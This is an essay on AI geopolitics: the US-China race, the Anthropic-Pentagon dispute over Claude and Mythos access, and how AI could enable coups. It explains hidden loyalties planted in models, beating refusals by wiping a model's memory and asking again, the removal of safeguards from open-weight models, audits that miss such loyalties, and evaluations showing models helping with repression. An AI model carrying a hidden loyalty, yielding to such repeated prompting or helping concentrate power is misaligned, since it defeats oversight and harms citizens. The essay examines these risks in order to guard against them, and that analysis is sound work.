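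Foreign developers like these models too. Gul reports that within a year of releasing its first MiMo models, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter traffic probably overstates China's share of the whole market, because it excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A downloaded model gives its maker less power over users than a subscription does. OpenAI can cut off a customer, but Moonshot can't take back a copy of Kimi that a company runs on its own computers. Popular downloadable models also don't bring in much money. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

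The influence may be slower and less visible. In 2025 CAISI warned of censorship and security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and a company that builds on one of these models may pass them on to its customers. Someone could also hide a flaw among the model's billions of parameters, where users would struggle to find it. Companies that depend on Chinese models will want the next version, and its developer could charge for it or keep it private.

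The House chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. LongCat was among the three most used models on OpenRouter within weeks of its release, which suggests that some customers can switch much faster. But those rankings reflect models that someone else hosts, which are easy to change. A company that has retrained a model on its own data and built products around it would find switching harder.

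Open-weight models may help China most by holding down American prices. Kimi, a Chinese model, cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June. If customers can pay much less for a Chinese model that is nearly as good as the best one, American developers will have less money to spend on data centres.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, argue that the outcome depends heavily on how centralised AGI development is. They interviewed 26 experts for RAND and described eight possible futures:

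| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers in a close race** | The United States and its allies lead together | China draws level in a new cold war | AGI spreads to many states, companies and criminals | A treaty follows an accident, but both sides evade it |
| **One clear leader** | The United States dominates, as in the 1990s | China dominates | AI systems take control | China turns to force, perhaps over Taiwan |

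They chose these futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the table doesn't mean that each has a one-in-eight chance.

It also doesn't quite support the importance they give to centralisation. Each row contains all four outcomes, so the winner can't be predicted from the degree of centralisation alone. It depends on other assumptions. In the future where the United States and its allies lead together, defences keep up with AI-enabled attacks, and the allies cooperate to deny chips to their rivals. In the future where the United States dominates alone, attackers have the advantage, so the US government takes direct control of AI and stays more than a year ahead.

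The scenario in which China wins depends on AGI being especially useful to authoritarian governments. In it, surveillance improves, obedient machines replace low-skilled workers, and China gains influence abroad by selling its systems, while unemployment, disinformation and unrest weaken the United States. Pavel and colleagues add that AI could give a dictator the honest advice that frightened subordinates often withhold. But AI can also flatter its users, as a withdrawn version of GPT-4o did, and a ruler who punished bad news might prefer a system that does.

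Centralisation affects how many people could misuse AGI. If AGI remains as expensive as today's best models, only large states and companies will have it. If it becomes cheap, governments may have to deal with criminals and political extremists who have it too. Chip shortages tend to keep AI expensive, while open-weight models tend to make it cheaper. Even with a free model, a small group would have much less compute to run it on than a state.

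### What can everyone else do?

A middle power is a state other than the United States or China that has significant economic or technical strength. Most middle powers now depend on one or both of those countries for advanced AI. Germany, Japan and France were once among the leaders in supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by 2025 they had only marginal roles in AI computing. Segal warns that American companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

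One option is to build frontier AI together. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have around 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade, slightly more than Europe. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil alone have announced almost 24 gigawatts of large data centres. One gigawatt could power several 100,000-chip training runs at once, so these countries would have enough hardware for a joint project if they built even part of what they've announced.

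Countries working on a joint project would find it harder to recruit researchers and agree on who was in charge. DeepSeek and Moonshot show that a fairly small company can get within months of the frontier, so a well-run joint project might manage that too. Its members would then have a model that nobody could take away, but they probably wouldn't win the race. Segal points out that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, countries that are behind may never catch up.

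A second option is to use control of a bottleneck in the AI hardware supply chain. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes most of the memory that Huawei lacks. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the United States can't keep AI hardware from its rivals without the help of such allies.

That gives the allies bargaining power, which they could use, for example, to get guaranteed access to the best American models. But they can't easily threaten to stop supplying the United States, because South Korea relies on American troops for its defence and Taiwan hopes for American help if China attacks. Refusing to sell would also encourage the United States to find other suppliers, as export controls have encouraged China to do.

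Many middle powers hope to gain more from using AI than from inventing it. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the Bennett School, a policy school at Cambridge, makes the case for this approach. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, and countries needed other investments and useful products before they gained much from it. Vietnam is combining a national technology company and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships. India sells other countries the digital public services it developed for itself. Britain has good researchers and strong financial and creative industries, but its government hasn't linked its spending on AI research to what public bodies buy.

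The Bennett School thinks the arms race picture harms middle powers because it makes their choice look like picking a side. A government that thinks this way may buy everything from one superpower, when it would do better to find out where it is vulnerable and support alternatives. Open-weight models are one alternative. A country that runs a Chinese model on its own computers doesn't depend entirely on China, since its copy will keep working if relations break down, although it will gradually fall behind newer models.

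This is good advice if AI spreads as electricity did. But the essay dismisses superintelligence within the next year as fanciful, so it gives little guidance to a country that takes the possibility seriously. If one state could dominate all the others, Vietnam's choice of suppliers would hardly matter, and middle powers would have the most reason to want limits on the race.

The race also affects countries like Brazil, even if they refuse to think of AI development as a race. Brazil has announced 2.5 gigawatts of large data centres, but since November American companies have needed a licence to sell it the most advanced chips.

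## Governments or companies

If AI makes the United States more powerful, the government may not hold that power. American companies now need a licence to sell their best chips to Brazil, but they still own the chips, and American developers own the leading models. In the nuclear race, governments owned the bombs and paid for most of the research behind them. By contrast, Segal reports that the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

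### What each side holds

A developer has the trained models and the staff who know how to build the next ones. It decides who may use a model and usually learns what the model can do before anyone else. Segal warns that governments may therefore be unprepared for a sudden advance or unaware of a serious weakness. A government that seized the data centres would still need the researchers, who could resign.

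Governments can pass laws, cancel contracts, refuse export licences and hold up permits for power stations. They also have courts and police, which no developer could defy for long. But a government that used force might wreck what it wanted, so it has good reason to bargain first.

These powers are less useful to a government without a leading developer of its own. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at only 5%, and its AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The European Union can fine an American developer or ban its product, but European companies may need that product to keep up.

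### Anthropic's two exceptions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether governments or companies prevail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. That autumn the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

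Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each exception. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but thought today's models were too unreliable to control them. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent such surveillance.

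The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees, not technology executives, should decide how to fight. Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argued that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

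Michael's example is a good argument against buying Claude on those terms, since a commander can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. But the Pentagon also wanted to punish Anthropic for refusing.

### The government's penalties

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation normally used against companies linked to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

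Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

The government's strongest means of pressuring Anthropic was its influence over the company's other customers. Losing a $200 million agreement would have done Anthropic limited harm, but the wider ban threatened far more because many of its customers also sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not dispute this.

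### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would. The evidence showed that once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

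Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email was hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a dangerous saboteur.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government under a broader law from 2018. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive if it might manipulate a product in a way that denies the buyer its use. Anthropic can't alter a model it has already delivered, but it decides how to train the next one, and the Pentagon can't use the same version forever. The majority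 also thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not to punish Anthropic for its opinions.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority: "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the supply of vital AI to the armed forces during a war. Governments may therefore find it easiest to overrule a developer when the stakes are highest.

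Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties' administrations supported the request. They feared that this and later governments could punish any company that fell out of favour, Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The court had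 not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Meanwhile, the label under the 2018 law remains in force, although Lin's ruling against the other label stands.

In practice the Pentagon has mostly got its way, because Anthropic could decide how the armed forces used Claude but not how they used other companies' AI. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Michael said that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work away from Claude, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but this did not stop OpenAI from selling to the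 Pentagon.

### Who may use Mythos

A developer has more bargaining power when nobody else has an equally good model. On 7 April, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Mythos was unusually good at breaking into software, so Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. The first partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase.

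About 50 organisations had access to Mythos at first, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Restricting access was probably sensible. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged the model's ability to exploit flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. But the restriction also meant that Anthropic, a private company, was choosing which banks and software makers could protect themselves first.

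The government wanted access to Mythos too, even while it was defending its label for Anthropic in court. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use the model, and on 17 April Amodei and the White House discussed working together on it. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos around that time.

In June the White House took over part of the decision. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Day reported in *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI* (2026) that the White House had barred foreign nationals from Mythos and that Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers. Two weeks later the authorities allowed limited access to Mythos 5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's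 Mythos AI Model* (2026).

The administration also wanted limits on OpenAI's newest models, and *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes the criticism that quickly followed. By mid-July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic now has three levels of access to Project Glasswing, for which security teams can apply.

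The White House went from watching Anthropic choose its customers to overruling the company in only about ten weeks. However, the White House already knew about the model involved, and was controlling who outside the company could use it. A developer could do a great deal with a model it never sold, such as speeding up its own research. If the developer told nobody, the government might not know that there was a model to restrict.

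### China's other levers

Chinese developers are also mostly private, but the Communist Party has ways of influencing them that an American president lacks. Many large companies have party committees. State bodies have bought small stakes in some technology businesses, including 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary, which came with a board seat. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2017 law requires organisations to help with the state's intelligence work.

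China's government can also stop a company with little warning. In November 2020 it halted a share sale by the financial technology company Ant Group that would have raised about $34 billion, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators. A Chinese developer that refused to help the armed forces would have little hope of publishing its reasons, suing the defence ministry and winning in one court, as Anthropic did.

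Segal adds that China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to move technologies like AI quickly from companies to the armed forces. But control over companies doesn't determine how the state will use it. So far, Chinese leaders have pushed developers towards industrial uses rather than a single superintelligence project. They have also let developers publish open-weight models, which gives up some of the state's control.

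### Will the government take over?

Segal thinks the leading companies are already becoming comparable to countries in some respects. For example, they could set technical standards before governments do. If they built superintelligence, he says, they could launch cyberattacks, gain political influence or invent new weapons. The events of 2026 make the comparison look premature, since a company that can be made to withdraw its main products is not much like a sovereign state. Superintelligence could change that, but only if the company had it before the government understood what it was.

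In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up. He did not think this required outright nationalisation, since the developers might remain private in name while working for the government much as Lockheed Martin does. The White House's intervention over Mythos fits his prediction that officials would get involved as the stakes rose, but they have been restricting and buying models rather than running the laboratories.

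A third possibility is that governments and companies become so useful to each other that they form an alliance. The government needs models, while companies want contracts, electricity and protection from foreign spies. President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about the influence of a "military-industrial complex" with similar shared interests. Such an alliance seems the most likely outcome in the near future, because even an administration that called Anthropic a security risk kept using its newest model. It could leave the public with less protection than a dispute between the two would, if officials and executives both gained from higher spending and greater secrecy.

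### One national project

Supporters of a single state project argue that it would end the race within the country. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google worked as one, none would have to cut its safety tests short for fear of falling behind the others. The government could also give the project military-grade security. Supporters add that voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

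One objection is that China would probably see such a project as an attempt at dominance and respond with its own. Researchers might also leave rather than work in secret for the armed forces. The government might lack the legal power to take over the companies. In 1952 President Truman seized American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A takeover would be much easier with an act of Congress or the companies' consent.

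Combining the companies into a single project would also make restraint easier, because fewer developers would have to agree to it. If three developers decide independently and each is 70% likely to accept a request to pause, the chance that all three accept is 0.7³, or 34%, compared with 70% for a single project with the same attitude.

The same arithmetic applies to abuse. If each of three developers has an 80% chance of refusing to build a tool for mass surveillance, the chance that at least one will build it is 49%. With a single project, the chance is 20%. The Pentagon's quick switch to OpenAI shows how little one refusal achieves when there are other suppliers.

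But a president can dismiss the head of a state project for refusing, and couldn't dismiss Amodei. After a few dismissals, the chance of a refusal might be much lower than 80%. Rival companies with good models could also help people detect or resist an abuse after it began, while a single state project would have no comparable rival. A state project might therefore be safer under a government with strong checks, but much more dangerous without them, especially if a few insiders tried to seize power.

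### Bills that would let the government say no

Congress could give the government more control without taking over the companies. By 4 December 2026, its members had proposed three major bills, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

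| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

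Schiff's approval rule would apply when a developer wanted to release a model, so it might not catch a model the developer used only for its own research. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice such a model. They would also reduce the advantage in knowledge that worries Segal, if they could understand what they saw and were free to report it.

David Sacks's complaint of "regulatory capture" about Amodei's similar plan also applies to these bills. Suppose complying costs every developer $100 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $500 million. The large company might welcome the expense if it kept smaller rivals out. It could also offer the regulator's staff well-paid jobs, which might make them reluctant to upset the company.

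This objection is serious for rules that cover every AI company, but weaker for rules that cover only frontier developers, because a newcomer would already need billions of dollars' worth of chips to compete with them. Political favouritism may be a greater danger to competition. A regulator that can block a model can also delay one from a company the president dislikes, and Lin found that the government had already punished Anthropic for its opinions.

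Public standards and a right of appeal would make such favouritism harder. Without them, a company has little protection from the kind of decision the White House made about Mythos in June. Congress was also considering a narrower safeguard, a ban on labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The ban was part of a defence bill for the following year, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing before Lin.

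The government might get these powers too late to use them well. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. At the rate of software progress that Sytsma used, developers could by then do eight times as much with the same chips.

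## How a few people could take power

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow to use force, and 190 members got inside and voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within about six hours. Obedient machines would probably have used force sooner than the soldiers did.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, so even a dictator has to keep many of them content or afraid. If AI can do their jobs, a small group needs far fewer helpers. A country could then beat its rivals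 in the AI race and still be taken over by a few of its own citizens.

Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with a 90% chance of agreeing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 agree is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance that the other five all agree is about 59%. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, and soldiers tend to watch what other soldiers do, so the true difference may be smaller. But a larger plot also has more people who might warn somebody.

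Copies of the same AI model don't decide independently, so if one copy obeys an order, most of the others probably will too. And if a model refuses, the plotters can do something they couldn't do with a colonel, which is wipe its memory of the conversation and ask again in different words. If it refuses nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, they have an 88% chance of getting at least one yes in 20 attempts.

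### Three routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier.

A leader could openly demand AI that obeys him personally. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to want AI that serves their own interests, and a president could present the demand as ordinary discipline, since the armed forces are supposed to obey their commander. But soldiers are also supposed to refuse illegal orders. If the machines that replace them don't refuse such orders, the armed forces would be more obedient than they have ever been.

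The second route is a hidden loyalty, where somebody involved in making a model trains it to behave normally while secretly favouring one person or group. This is more flexible than a backdoor, in which a particular phrase sets off harmful behaviour. Once AI does most AI research, a model with a hidden loyalty might train its successors to share it, including those that armed forces buy. The plotters would not need to control every weapon. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the other forces stood aside.

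*AI Integrity* (2026) ranks ways of tampering with models, from political bias to hidden loyalties. It concedes that some of these attacks are unlikely with today's AI, partly because the United States and China are not yet in an urgent race to AGI.

The third route is exclusive access. If a few insiders had a much stronger model than anyone else, they could run many copies of it to plan a coup, break into computers and influence the public. Project Glasswing is a mild form of this, since only trusted organisations get Mythos. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes Mythos as Fable 5 without its safeguards. A secret model that only five people could use would be far more dangerous, because dozens of organisations know what Mythos can do.

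### Presidents, executives and commanders

The three most obvious candidates start with different advantages:

| Candidate | Already has | Still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Legal command of the armed forces and emergency powers | AI that will obey illegal orders |
| Company executive | Control over training and the first use of new models | Weapons and a claim to govern |
| Military commander | Troops, weapons and bases | Control over the weapons' AI, and other forces that stand aside |

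At present, a head of state could seize power most easily. An elected president already runs the government, so he can ignore a court or cancel an election without storming the capital. He does have to stop the people below him from refusing, and obedient AI would help him do that. This kind of seizure, called a self-coup, is also harder to recognise, since each order comes from someone who is normally entitled to give orders.

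A company executive would find it easier to plant a hidden loyalty or keep a model secret, but could not give orders to soldiers. That could change if the armed forces came to rely on the company's models. Amodei has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power has gathered in AI companies "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). A military commander has the traditional means for a coup but the least influence over AI training. The commander would have the best chance if the armed forces had bought autonomous weapons that obeyed anyone of the right rank without checking whether an order was legal.

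These people might also need one another. Sam Altman has said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order. If he kept his word, a president who wanted OpenAI's help would have to find somebody else at the company, or another company.

### Amodei's ranking

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei lists those he fears most "in order of severity", based on how much AI they have, how much political power they start with and whether they have a history of repression.

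The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI for surveillance, including of the Uyghurs. Democracies with strong AI industries come second. Amodei wants them to have powerful AI for their defence, but worries that they could turn it on their own citizens. Their usual safeguards work partly because it takes many people to run an army or a spy agency, and AI tools can be run by very few. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, since they could seize the computers but don't make frontier models themselves. AI companies come last. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, whom they could try to brainwash. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do is illegal or would look very suspicious.

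Amodei runs one of the companies he ranks last, and admits that this is awkward. The ranking also supports the export controls he wants, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. According to The Decoder, critics accuse Anthropic of using fear to limit competition. But Amodei also says that ordinary corporate governance probably isn't enough to control companies like his, which doesn't obviously serve his interests.

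*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei confuses two dangers. An autocratic government threatens its own people, but it threatens other countries only if it is aggressive, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. The objection is fair if the ranking is used to argue for an arms race. Amodei would presumably reply that he also fears conquest, because a country with far better AI could outwit every other.

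His order is also less useful for predicting coups. China's leaders already have nearly unchecked power, so they don't need a coup to build an AI tyranny. A seizure of power would change much more in a democracy, his second category. Hidden loyalties are easiest to plant in AI models at the companies he puts last, because those companies train the models. Companies may deserve their low rank today, while governments still have all the soldiers, but companies would rank higher if governments handed more of their work to AI they didn't understand.

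### How racing helps plotters

People who want the United States to race often say it must do so to save democracy from Chinese superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman answer that an American project could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. If an AI system could overwhelm China's armed forces, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of those few.

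A race makes the risk of a few people taking power worse because the AI project would have to be quick and secret, with no chance for the public to influence it. Measures that hid it from Chinese spies would also hide it from most of Congress and the press. A single national project would put the best models under one set of managers. The fear of losing would make emergency powers easier to justify, and a leader could accuse anyone who opposed those powers of helping China.

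American democracy survived the Manhattan Project, which was also quick, secret and centralised, but an atomic bomb is little use for arresting judges or watching journalists, and AI could help with both. The bomb also took more than 100,000 workers to build, and it didn't enable any of them to do without the rest of the population.

The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for safety work has a drawback, because it would also give a few insiders two years with AI that nobody else could match. At the rate of software progress that Sytsma used, they could do 16 times as much as a rival with the same chips. In a close race, plotters would have less time before somebody else got a similar model.

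A balance of power between countries wouldn't solve the problem either. Amodei warns that even if several countries had strong AI and none could conquer the others, each might use it to repress its own people. The citizens would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

### What AI could not supply

Plotters would still need physical force. Amodei imagines millions of armed drones that could follow every citizen around, but he notes that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what might be possible. Building the factories for such an army would take years. Until then, human soldiers and police could arrest the plotters, and an electricity company could cut off their data centre, so a company executive probably could not seize a large country soon, however good the company's models were. But a president already commands an army, so AI would have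 to replace only the people in it who might refuse orders.

The plotters would also need other people to accept them as rulers. Tax officials, banks and foreign governments would have to decide whether to recognize their authority. AI propaganda might persuade some people and surveillance might frighten others, but nobody knows how well either would work on people who had just seen a coup. If AI could also do most of the work in the economy, the plotters would need people's consent less, because a general strike would no longer hurt them much.

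A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI. They would be using AI to avoid involving other people, so they could hardly have people supervise it, and a system with its own goals might take power instead. This risk should worry the plotters, but people who think they could rule a country may ignore it, and the danger to everyone else would be even greater.

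### Who could resist?

Courts can rule against a president, as Judge Lin did in the Anthropic case, but they depend on officials to enforce their rulings. If a president's AI systems did the officials' work, a ruling might have no effect unless the systems obeyed the courts.

Rival developers are a better check on a company executive than on a president. If one company planned a coup, the others could lend the government equally good models to help stop it. They are less likely to resist the government, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon suggests, although a company might behave differently if it were asked to help cancel an election.

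Armed forces can best resist a takeover when they are divided. If the army, navy and police used AI from different developers and answered to different people, plotters would have to corrupt several systems. Using several suppliers, which the Pentagon came to favour after its dispute with Anthropic, would also make it harder for one hidden loyalty to spread to every system.

Whoever takes power can't switch off open-weight models, so citizens could go on using them to organise or to look for signs of tampering. But these models lag behind the best ones, which would matter much more during an intelligence explosion, and a citizen with a laptop has far less compute than a government with a data centre. Plotters could also use open-weight models, after removing their safeguards.

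### Do today's models refuse?

If AI replaces people who can refuse orders, it may be possible to train the AI to refuse as well, but current models do this unreliably.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or reducing somebody else's. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from another party for the user's own benefit. They refused 13.8% of these when the loser would be an individual and 41.3% when it would be a whole society, so models seem more cautious when more people would lose power. But many of the requests could be innocent, such as asking how to win a promotion that displaces the boss, and none specified illegal means. The researchers also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. The low average therefore doesn't measure how often models would help with a coup.

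In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall used more obviously sinister requests. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 scenarios, such as building a system to track protesters. When he asked directly, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every time, while Grok complied with half of the requests and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. But when he asked for small changes to software plainly meant for repression, all five almost always helped. ChatGPT, for example, fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens without questioning its purpose. A government building such a system would mostly make small requests like these.

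AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgements. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic has since begun to train and test Claude with his scenarios, and its newer models do better. The newsletter also says researchers need to keep new scenarios secret, because a good score means less if the model was trained on the test.

Hall also says that his test can't show what insiders could do with special access. Even ordinary access may be enough to change a model's behaviour. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction, of the kind a company or government can place before every conversation, made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. An executive could go further and retrain the model.

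Refusal can also help people who seize power illegitimately. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found that models tend to refuse to help people break rules, even when the rules are unjust or the authority behind them is illegitimate. The study covered 1,290 queries to 18 models, according to Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*. The models often suggested using official channels instead, which is poor advice if the plotters control them. After a successful coup, such a model might refuse to help the resistance because resisting was illegal.

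### Safeguards and their weak points

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, whoever asks. Anthropic has written such a rule into the document that sets out Claude's values, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains. Under that rule, Claude should not help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the document. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the document also doesn't say who may change its rules or who has to approve a change. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* finds it extremely unclear what Claude should do if the people with authority over it are illegitimate. Lawfare argues that the company that builds and configures the model holds the real power,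 rather than the model. Claude's rules don't stop someone at Anthropic who can train another version from leaving them out.

Hall describes a deeper disagreement about such rules, over who decides which requests are authoritarian. A model that refuses such requests must be able to recognise them, and "streamlining content moderation" might mean ordinary administration or censorship. If a company decides which it is, an elected government loses some of its authority to a private business, as Hegseth complained. But if the model does whatever an official asks, it removes the check that reluctant officials used to provide. One solution would be for legislators to write the rules for government AI, so that a refusal enforced the law rather than a company's opinions.

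Independent inspectors could look for hidden loyalties in AI models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small experimental models with a hidden loyalty and found that tests from outside mostly missed it. Checks of the training data did better. Inspectors would therefore need to see how a developer trained its model, and to be sure that nobody had altered the records, especially the insiders under suspicion, who are the people most able to do so.

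Companies could also stop any one person from using a powerful model alone. They could require several people to approve large uses of compute, keep records that executives can't delete, and give outsiders access to equally strong models. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, build up private stocks of military hardware or manipulate the public in their own favour. Such promises can lapse, as Anthropic's promise to pause did. Giving outsiders access is also risky, because each additional group with a model like Mythos could misuse it or let someone steal it.

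Amodei's main fear about military AI is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". He wants more direct oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. For example, a drone army might need approval from several officers before it could operate inside the country, and might accept only orders that a court could later review. Commanders may resist anything that slows them down in a war, but a rule that applied only at home would hardly hinder them against a foreign enemy.

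Whoever runs these checks could also abuse them. A president could accuse a developer of planting a hidden loyalty, then use the investigation to replace its managers with his own supporters. Lin's finding that the government used a security label to punish Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. Congress could reduce the danger by letting courts review such accusations and by dividing the power to appoint inspectors. It would be wise to do so before anyone has an AI system worth seizing, while no one knows who might control it.

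## Whether AI systems themselves would hold the power

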